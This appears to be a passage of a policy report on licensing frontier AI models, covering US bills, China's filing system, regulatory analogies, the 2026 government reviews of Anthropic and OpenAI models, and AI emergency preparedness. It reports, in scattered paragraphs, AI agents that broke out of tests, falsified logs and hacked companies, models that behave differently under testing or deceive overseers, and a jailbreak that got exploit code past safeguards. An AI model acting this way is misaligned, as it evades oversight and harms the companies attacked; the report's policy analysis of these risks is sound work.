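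The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that September. According to Sen. Blumenthal's office, developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit applicants. To get a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. Most of these conditions concern how a company works, so the framework was closer to licensing the company than to approving each model.

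The framework gave GPT-4 as an example of a sophisticated model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold in today's American laws. The senators would therefore have required licences from considerably more companies than those laws cover. A year later, Blumenthal was still promoting licensing for high-risk development, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a September 2024 hearing.

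In September 2025 the two senators turned part of the framework into a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit models for testing by the Department of Energy before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer that deployed one without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill did not set a level of risk at which the department would have to refuse a model. It left that question to a plan for permanent oversight, which the department would send to Congress about a year later.

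By then the industry's position had changed. Altman told another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the bipartisan House draft of June 2026 took the same view and substituted disclosure for approval. Trump's executive order that month expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, although the Center for American Progress argues that his administration later created it in practice.

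The summer's breakouts revived interest in checks before release. On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to establish a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In September Schiff called for independent monitors inside every AI company, and wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that legislation was necessary to require them. In October he told a technology summit that profit and a "collective action problem" made voluntary safeguards insufficient, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Under a licence, a careful company would not fall behind by waiting, because its rivals in the same market would have to wait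 too.

### The MONITOR Act's procedure

Schiff's office announced MONITOR as part of a "major AI safety package", in a release carried by Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, independent verification organisations would evaluate advanced models under a new Commerce Department regulator, and developers could not release a model without approval.

Verifiers would matter more under MONITOR than under the FRONTIER Act. FRONTIER would also let the government block a dangerous model, but it would not make every release wait for approval. Under MONITOR, an unfavourable report on any advanced model could cost its developer months of sales, which gives the developer a much stronger reason to look for a lenient verifier. The protections that worked in Gujarat, such as having the regulator assign the verifiers, would therefore be more valuable in a licensing system than in a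 reporting one.

The burden of a release licence depends heavily on how it treats updates. Leading developers release new versions every few weeks or months, many of them small improvements on the last. Requiring full approval for each would overwhelm the verifiers, while exempting updates would let a developer reach a dangerous level of capability in small steps. Drug and aircraft regulators use shorter reviews for changes to an approved product, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk. Regulators approved it in 2017 as a variant of an older aircraft, but its new flight-control software could push the nose down and contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI regulator could require a full review whenever a new version scores much higher on tests of dangerous capabilities, even if the developer calls it a minor update.

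MONITOR leaves stronger state laws in place, so California could in principle add its own approval requirement, though few states have the expertise to run one.

### China's filing system

China has required something close to a licence since August 2023. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, such services include almost any public chatbot.

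The company tests its service or hires someone to test it, then applies to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials there examine the documents and test the model with their own questions before passing the application to the national office. The procedure is officially a filing, but it works as a licence because a company cannot launch its service until the authorities accept the filing. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, after the new rules took effect.

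Technical requirements issued in February 2024 set the pass marks. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of ordinary questions. Few American proposals include a limit on overcaution like this last one.

China could set numerical standards partly because its test is mainly about the content of a model's answers, which an official can read and judge acceptable or not. The test covers 31 risks, starting with threats to state power and "core socialist values" and including discrimination, trade secrets and privacy. The document mentions weapons, malware, deception and self-replication only as longer-term concerns that developers should watch. A Chinese approval is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from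 catastrophic misuse.

China's filing system has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing models. The authorities had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. But the system applies only to services for the public in mainland China, so it does not cover models a company uses internally or services it offers only abroad.

### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors

Supporters of licensing often point out that governments already require approval before other dangerous products can be used. In each case the applicant must show that the product is safe enough, and the regulator does not have to prove that it is dangerous.

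| Product | What the applicant must show | Length of review | What the regulator can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | Benefits outweigh risks, with substantial evidence that the drug works | About 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs, after a 60-day initial check | Recoveries, side effects and deaths in trial patients, against a comparison group |
| New airliner design | Compliance with detailed safety rules | 5 to 9 years, overlapping with development | Strength, flight performance and failure rates of parts |
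| Nuclear reactor | Adequate protection of public health and safety | About 4 years for the Vogtle reactors in Georgia; a 2025 executive order set a limit of 18 months | Reliability of parts and physical limits, from which engineers estimate the chance of an accident |
| AI service in China | Acceptable answers and lawful training data | Often several months | The share of test answers that officials accept |

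Reviewing a frontier model could not take as long as certifying an airliner, because models become outdated within months. Trump's June order asked developers for no more than 30 days of voluntary review. But a model can still do a great deal of harm before it is outdated, and its weights can remain in circulation long after the developer has replaced it.

The bigger difference is that the risks of a frontier model are harder to measure than those of a drug or an aircraft. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, and researchers can compare patients who take it with patients who don't. Aircraft engineers can bend a wing until it breaks, and they know how often parts fail, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ask them to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, roughly one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for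 a frontier model, which may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Nuclear power is the closest comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cannot test a reactor's safety by causing a meltdown, so it relies on calculations. Engineers list the ways an accident could begin, estimate the probability that each safeguard fails and combine the results. Some AI developers' safety cases use similar reasoning, but with much less data. Reactor engineers have thousands of reactor-years of records on pumps and valves, while AI evaluators have a few years of experience with models that change all the time. An AI model might also actively look for a way around the safeguards.

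A regulator can license models without a good estimate of their total risk by setting narrower requirements. It could refuse a model that gives a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon, or one whose developer has not protected the weights. Either failing is easier to establish than the probability of catastrophe. But approval would cover only the dangers someone thought to test for.

### When is a review worth the delay?

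The amount of harm a review prevents depends on its quality. Let *p* be the chance that a model would cause serious harm if released, *H* the size of that harm and *s* the share of harmful models that the review catches. Reviewing a model then prevents an expected harm of *p × s × H*.

The review also has costs. Every model waits, at a cost of *c*. The reviewers wrongly hold a share *f* of safe models, and each wrongful hold costs *w*. Review is worthwhile when:

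*p × s × H > c + (1 − p) × f × w*

As an invented example, suppose *p* is 1%, *H* is $100 billion, *s* is 50%, *c* is $0.3 billion, *f* is 5% and *w* is $2 billion. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $0.5 billion. The expected cost is $0.3 billion for the delay plus 0.99 × 0.05 × $2 billion, or about $0.1 billion, for wrongful holds. The review is therefore worth about $0.1 billion more than it costs. The table shows the result when some of these assumptions change.

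| Case (all numbers invented) | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Is review worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion | Yes |
| Review catches 30% of harmful models | $0.3 billion | $0.4 billion | No |
| Stricter review: catches 60%, wrongly holds 15% | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion | About even |
| Minor update with a 0.1% chance of serious harm | $0.05 billion | $0.4 billion | No |
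| Harm of $1 trillion | $5 billion | $0.4 billion | Yes, by a wide margin |

Under the starting assumptions, the review has to catch about 40% of harmful models to break even. The stricter reviewer saves another $0.1 billion by catching more of them, but the extra wrongful holds cost about $0.2 billion. If the $0.3 billion is the cost of a 30-day wait and that cost rises in proportion to time, the longest worthwhile review is about 40 days. A 90-day review would be justified only if the chance of serious harm were about 2%. The minor update case is a good reason to reserve full review for models substantially more capable than their predecessors.

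The inequality leaves out two effects that favour licensing. A developer that expects a review will probably fix problems before applying, which lowers *p* even if the reviewers never refuse anything, and reviewers learn from each model they examine. It also leaves out two drawbacks of refusing a dangerous model, which are that any good the model would have done is lost and that a competitor may release something similar anyway. The formula also treats a disaster as a financial loss that someone can cover, which makes little sense for an event that kills a large part of humanity. For harm on that scale, people who disagree about *p* by a factor of 100 will reach opposite conclusions, and they can't settle their disagreement by calculation.

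A further problem with *f* is that regulators have a reason to be overcautious. An official who approves a product that kills people faces hearings and headlines, but the people who suffer because a good product came late usually never find out. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, a 1973 study of the 1962 drug law, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the market had fallen by more than half, with little sign that the remaining ones were better. Other researchers pointed out that the decline began before the law and also occurred in other countries. The size of the effect is disputed, but an AI regulator would have the same incentive to be overcautious.

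### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Senator Ted Cruz has long argued that licensing would hurt new companies most. In *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*, from the Biden years, he called licensing regimes "extremely onerous" and said such guardrails were often infeasible for startups. People were similarly suspicious of Altman's 2023 proposal because OpenAI was already ahead and could afford the lawyers.

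The cost of applying is unlikely to be the main obstacle at the frontier. The FDA charges about $4.7 million to review a new drug that requires clinical data, and can waive the fee for a small company's first application. A company that can pay for a training run above 10²⁶ operations can afford a comparable fee. Delay is a more serious problem, because a startup with one model and no revenue may run out of money during a three-month wait, while a large developer can rely on income from its existing products. Established companies would also gain if their existing models stayed on sale without review while newcomers had to apply.

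A legislature can reduce this advantage by keeping the threshold high, applying the same tests to models already on the market, and giving applicants a firm deadline. It can also keep competitors out of the decision. Many American states require a hospital to get a "certificate of need" before it expands, and let existing hospitals argue that the area does not need the expansion. An AI licence should depend on safety alone. Even so, licensing would probably concentrate the industry somewhat, because any fixed requirement is easier for a big company to meet. How much this matters depends on how many new companies would otherwise reach the frontier.

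### Could companies or politicians control the regulator?

A regulator can also come to serve the companies it regulates. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, because each company has a great deal at stake while each member of the public has very little. The risk is greater when the regulator relies on companies for information. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and a House committee concluded in 2020 that this had created conflicts of interest and that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software. An AI regulator would depend on developers even more, since they would know far more about their models than anyone else.

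Deadlines create pressure too. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that finance much of the FDA's reviewing, and in return the agency aims to decide within a set time. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If the finding is right, a deadline protects applicants from endless delay but reduces safety somewhat. That trade-off matters when AI companies ask for decisions in 30 days.

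The usual remedies for regulatory capture are to publish the reasons for each decision, limit the movement of staff between the regulator and the industry, and let outsiders challenge approvals as well as refusals. These help, but the US Federal Aviation Administration had many of them and still certified the 737 MAX. Even so, an imperfect licence should be compared with leaving the decision to the developer, which also has an interest in the outcome.

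Political abuse is a more immediate worry. A president who controls licensing can delay the models of a company he dislikes, or demand changes to a model's answers about politics. China's system shows that a government can use approval to control political speech. In the United States, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access in June 2026. It lifted the restriction weeks later but reserved the right to reconsider. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis.

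Both sides can cite that episode, because the government acted without a licensing law. A good statute would list the permitted grounds for refusal, require written reasons and give the developer a quick appeal to a court. Those limits would have made it harder to act against Anthropic without explanation. An independent commission would add some distance from the president, but perhaps not much. The law allows no more than three of the NRC's five members to come from one party, yet Trump dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a reason.

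Courts might limit a licensing scheme, because American courts are hostile to systems that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and that a court must be able to review the decision promptly. In 1999 a federal appeals panel applied similar reasoning to encryption software in *Bernstein v. United States*, although the court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. Whether model weights count as speech is unsettled. A developer that publishes weights openly would have a stronger free-speech claim than one that sells access to a hacking tool. A licence would be easier to defend if it depended on a model's capabilities rather than the content of its output.

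### Models a release licence would not reach

An American licence would not stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights abroad, and people in the United States could download them. The regulator could not recall those copies, or copies of an American open-weight model after its release. This is a reason to examine open-weight models more strictly than models a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw.

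The government could forbid American companies to host or sell unlicensed models, wherever they came from. This would keep such models out of most large businesses, but it would do little to stop a criminal group from running one on its own computers. The licence's value depends on how soon an equally dangerous model appears elsewhere. If the gap is two years, holding back an American model gives software companies time to repair weaknesses and laboratories time to prepare defences, but if it is two weeks, the main effect is that American developers lose customers. Cooperation with other governments would lengthen the gap.

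Harm that occurs before release is harder to address without changing what the licence covers. The July attack on Hugging Face came out of an internal test at OpenAI. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, as Lau and colleagues recount. A licence to release a model would not have prevented either incident. In the worked example, if half of the expected harm occurred before release, a review that caught half of the harmful models would prevent only a quarter of the total harm, or $0.25 billion, and would no longer be worth its cost.

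This is why the coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked for models to be examined before deployment "both internally and externally". Rep. Whitesides's office says a separate House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how AI systems develop their successors. The bill would only monitor this work.

Requiring a full licence for internal use would be difficult. Developers save and test many versions of a model during training, and they discover dangers through this testing. Requiring a regulator to approve every experiment would delay safety research as well as other work.

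Drug and aircraft law offer a way around this. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its plan to the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. An aircraft maker can fly a prototype under an experimental certificate, which can limit where it flies and who may be on board. An AI law could treat internal use similarly. Before giving a much more capable model access to the internet or to its own research systems, a developer would notify the regulator, describe how it would contain and monitor the model, and wait a few weeks for an objection. It would still need full approval to release the model. This system would work only if developers recognised which models were much more capable and the regulator had enough staff to object in time.

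## Does the United States already license models without a law?

No US law requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI held back one of its own at the White House's request. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that companies wait for government approval anyway. The administration responds that its reviews are voluntary and that companies decide when to release their models.

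### From Mythos to the June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their systems. The White House soon intervened in its deployment. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that officials had no specific authority to block deployment and no threshold for doing so, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored them. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

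In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The companies cooperated partly to avoid harsher measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Later that month the White House abruptly postponed an executive order on AI (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026), but Trump signed a nearly identical one on 2 June. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review of each model, but the signed order allows 30 days.

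The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary procedure with three parts:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its hacking ability.
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
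3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The 30 days also end with a release to trusted partners, not the public. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have a model to themselves, so a developer and the government could agree to keep it from everyone else indefinitely.

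Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This disclaimer does not stop an agency from using its powers under other laws, which the order expressly preserves. A company cannot enforce the disclaimer either, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

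Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted security partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received an order barring every foreign national from both models, including those in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute.

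The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior administration official instead blames the company's conduct, saying that Anthropic was unwilling to address the government's concerns and had damaged its trust. Outsiders must rely mostly on Anthropic's account to judge how minor the bypass was.

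On 26 June Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on that model. On 30 June it lifted all the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. The classifier stops the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

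Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to his letter, seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. It is therefore hard to call Anthropic's participation in later reviews voluntary.

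### How export-control law reached a public model

Export controls normally restrict goods, software and technical information leaving the country, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for such exports. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which helps explain why the June order covered people who had not left California.

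Commerce publishes most of its controls, but it can also send a company a private "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for particular transactions. It has done this fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In its letter to Anthropic, Commerce treated the model as controlled technology and giving someone access over the internet as a release of that technology. Because a public service has foreign users whom the company can't easily identify, the export rule also became a domestic ban.

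The legal theory is open to challenge at several points, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- **The model as technology.** The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify that item. The Biden administration's export rule had covered model weights, but not models as such.
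- **Remote access as an export.** In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power.
- **The letter's reach.** One of its two legal grounds was a regulation meant to keep items from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce used it to restrict every foreign person in the world.

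Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the government a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its statutory powers. Such suits are difficult because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. The controls ended after 18 days, so a court may never rule on the department's legal theory, and Commerce could use it again.

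### GPT-5.6, the unpublished framework and Astra

OpenAI received no such letter, but in late June two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and released a limited preview on 26 June. OpenAI executives told reporters that day that the voluntary framework did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

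CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had the green light for a broad launch, which followed two days later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that the company had made many changes during its talks with officials (Fortune, 2026). In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official disputes the term "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

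The administration finished its framework in early August but decided not to publish it. Officials showed it to a group of companies but did not let them photograph or scan it, so the companies have had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The framework defines a covered model so loosely that one source summarised the definition as "you know what I mean".

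Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives more detail on the text, based on accounts from people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models, which only the developer can run or license out, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. It does not clearly define either condition, and "national security risk" could cover much more than the hacking ability in the June order. During the 30-day review, the developer has to keep the model in a secure environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. These requirements could reduce the danger from internal use, which a licence to release a model would not cover.

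Models with openly available weights are exempt from review. This spares many smaller developers the process, but nobody can recall these models after release.

The next major test was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The government reviewed the model before its release. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman says the review was voluntary and adds, "But we of course did it." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said officials had not asked for any changes.

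Evidence about later releases is less direct. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In December, Hashim and colleagues described approval before release as the administration's existing practice, which suggests that reviews continued. The June order does not require anyone to announce a review or its result.

### Does this amount to licensing?

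*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. It says the government determines what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. The think tank sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after watching a competitor lose its newest products overnight.

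In support of the administration's position, companies can legally release a model without submitting it for review. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) makes a similar point about Astra, that the government could not have withheld approval because it had no power to grant it. Brockman's remark that officials asked for no changes is therefore weak evidence that Astra was safe.

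Some critics on the right nevertheless agree that this is licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto, "involuntary" licensing system. Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence. The think tank wrote this in late June, before officials had finished the framework, but the vague definitions reported in August did little to clarify the requirements.

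Just Security's article on the order takes a third position. It argues that a mandatory permit system without a statute would quickly fail in court, so the order depends on companies' willingness to take part. Large developers have reason to do so because they can help choose the trusted partners and write the rules, and official approval can protect their lead over smaller competitors. In this account, the arrangement gives both the government and the largest companies more power. This explanation fits the continued cooperation on Astra better than threats alone, but OpenAI's complaint about the limits on GPT-5.6 suggests that pressure also mattered.

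Anthropic says it had worked with the government and Britain's AI Security Institute for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, which makes it harder to argue that the government was punishing the company for refusing review. Other developers could reasonably conclude that, besides cooperating with testers, they had to satisfy officials with the result, which is close to how a licence works.

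The table compares the practice with the approval of new drugs, which is licensing in the full legal sense.

| Question | New drugs | Frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What needs approval? | Every new drug | Nothing by law; the framework asks developers to submit the most capable closed models |
| What must the company show? | Safety, and substantial evidence that the drug works | Unpublished |
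| How long does it take? | Usually 6 or 10 months, after a 60-day check | Up to 30 days under the framework; the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 |
| What happens if the company goes ahead anyway? | It breaks the law | Unknown, though Commerce has claimed the power to impose export controls |
| Can the company appeal? | Yes, through a hearing and then a federal court | The June order provides no appeal |

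"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, which most customers could not use until officials were satisfied. The term fits Astra less well. The hardest question is what would happen to a company that refused a review, since no leading developer is known to have refused one.

### What discretion gains and costs

The government acted much faster than it could have by writing a regulation. Commerce intervened three days after Fable 5's launch and lifted the controls 18 days later, once Anthropic had a fix. It could also treat the two models differently, restoring some organisations' access to Mythos 5 while Fable 5 stayed offline. Officials who decide case by case don't need a fixed threshold that the next model may make obsolete. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that another administration might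 have acted similarly over Mythos.

Secrecy has some justification too. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and adversaries would learn what the government considers dangerous. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts the need for security reviews but says that much less about them has to be secret. For decades the government has published the thresholds in its export rules for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish the capabilities that trigger a review without publishing the test questions.

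Without published criteria, a developer cannot tell what it has to fix before launch. Anthropic argued that new frontier releases would essentially stop if the government recalled any developer's model over one narrow bypass. No known safeguard resists every bypass. Developers may respond by blocking far more than they need to, as Anthropic did with its new classifier.

Outsiders also can't check whether the government treats companies equally. Ten days after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which rivalled Mythos at hacking, and the update drew little political reaction, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). The difference in treatment might be justified because OpenAI aimed that release at security companies and researchers, while Fable 5 was on sale to the public. But the June order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted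 partners could use.

Thomas and colleagues recount that Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk for refusing to let anyone use its models to monitor Americans en masse or to run weapons without human control. The dispute invites the suspicion that Commerce acted out of hostility, though it does not prove it. That makes the lack of published reasons more damaging, because Commerce could have answered the suspicion by showing that it applied the same test to both companies. The Center for American Progress also worries that a future president could secretly give one party's campaign early access to a model and deny it to the other.

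Large companies can manage more easily without formal rules. Altman could discuss GPT-5.6 directly with the commerce and treasury secretaries, but a startup probably could not. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), companies that have not seen the framework may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

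Conservative critics also worry about China. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI — but they're classified* (2026) argues that a 30-day wait gives Chinese companies time to catch up. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* puts China's leading models six to ten months behind American ones, so the delay on its own is fairly small, at most about a sixth of the lead.

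Unpredictability may hurt American developers more than the delay itself. The Economist quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of cybersecurity, as saying that many companies have prepared to switch to Chinese open-weight models. A business that lost access to Fable 5 on a Friday evening has good reason to keep a substitute that Washington cannot withdraw. A statute such as the MONITOR Act could make reviews more predictable by adding published criteria, but it would also remove companies' nominal freedom to refuse a review.

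## What does preparing for an AI emergency involve?

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system is causing serious harm, or is about to, and someone has to act within hours or days to limit the harm. Preparing for one means deciding in advance who will notice it, who will take charge and what they will do. An emergency would leave less time than the three days the Commerce Department took to act against Fable 5 in June, when nobody was under attack.

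Planners mostly worry about four kinds of emergency:

- Criminals or a foreign government could use AI to attack hospitals, banks and power companies at the same time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March 2026 that the best public models had gone in eighteen months from almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company network to completing more than half, according to the University of Surrey.
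- Someone could get a model's help in making a biological weapon.
- A thief could copy a frontier model's weights and strip out its safeguards.
- A model could act outside its developer's control, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Different AI emergencies would involve different responders. An engineered disease would at first look like any other outbreak, and doctors might treat patients for weeks before anyone learned that someone had used a chatbot to help create it. Nobody can recall stolen model weights, so after a theft officials would mainly try to catch the thief and warn likely targets.

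### The 2024 recommendations

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked whether the US government could handle three AI emergencies: loss of control of an AI system, theft of model weights by a foreign actor, and development of a biological weapon by users who get around a public model's safeguards. They wrote a plausible scenario for each and looked for the points at which officials could notice and act.

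In the loss-of-control scenario, a new model speeds up a company's AI research tenfold. Tests suggest that the model is nearly able to deceive the scientists overseeing it and may soon be able to hack its way out of the company's secure research space. The company puts it to work anyway, fearing that a less careful rival will do so first. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know whom in government to call or whether anyone would take them seriously.

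Several of the paper's ten recommendations address that last problem. An agency would regularly interview developers' employees, a hotline would have staff who can recognise an AI emergency, and government auditors would work inside the companies. A new emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security officials. The government would also write response plans with "red lines" that activate them, decide which agency does what, and hold regular drills. It would train more officials, require developers to protect their model weights, and set up ways to contact other governments quickly.

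Some of these ideas have since appeared in other forms. Three states have passed incident reporting laws, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. The emergency unit and the agreed red lines still have no public equivalent. Wasil and colleagues pointed to the White House's pandemic preparedness office as an example of what government can do, but the Trump administration left it almost without staff in 2025. An office that prepares for rare events is easy to neglect because nobody notices the loss until one happens.

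### Detecting an emergency and judging how bad it is

More recent plans focus on loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that most follow the sequence cybersecurity teams already use. Responders detect the incident, judge its severity, alert someone with the authority to act, contain the damage, restore what was lost and investigate the cause.

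Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) find in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that detecting an AI emergency relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Experts also disagree about which warning signs matter most. Open-weight models may not be monitored at all, because anyone can run and modify a copy privately.

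*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests that developers write a "national security case" before deploying a model, setting out their claims about its safety. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident. If a developer had claimed that the model could not leave its test environment, an escape would count even if nobody was hurt. California's law misses this kind of event. The system would depend on the quality of the claims, however, because few events would count as incidents if the claims were vague.

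Officials already have scales for the severity of cyberattacks. The American scale runs from 0 to 5, and the British one has six categories, with "national cyber emergency" at the top. Both mainly measure effects, so an AI model that had escaped but not yet done anything would rate low on either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale for loss of control. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. The signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

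The July breakout is hard to place on this scale. The agents falsified their logs and broke into another company, which fits part of level 4, but the breakout was a single episode that began in a test, which suggests level 2. Two competent officials could disagree about the level for a day. A government could avoid some of that delay by tying actions to simple facts, such as by requiring a call to a duty officer after any unexplained copying of frontier weights.

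### Who gets the call?

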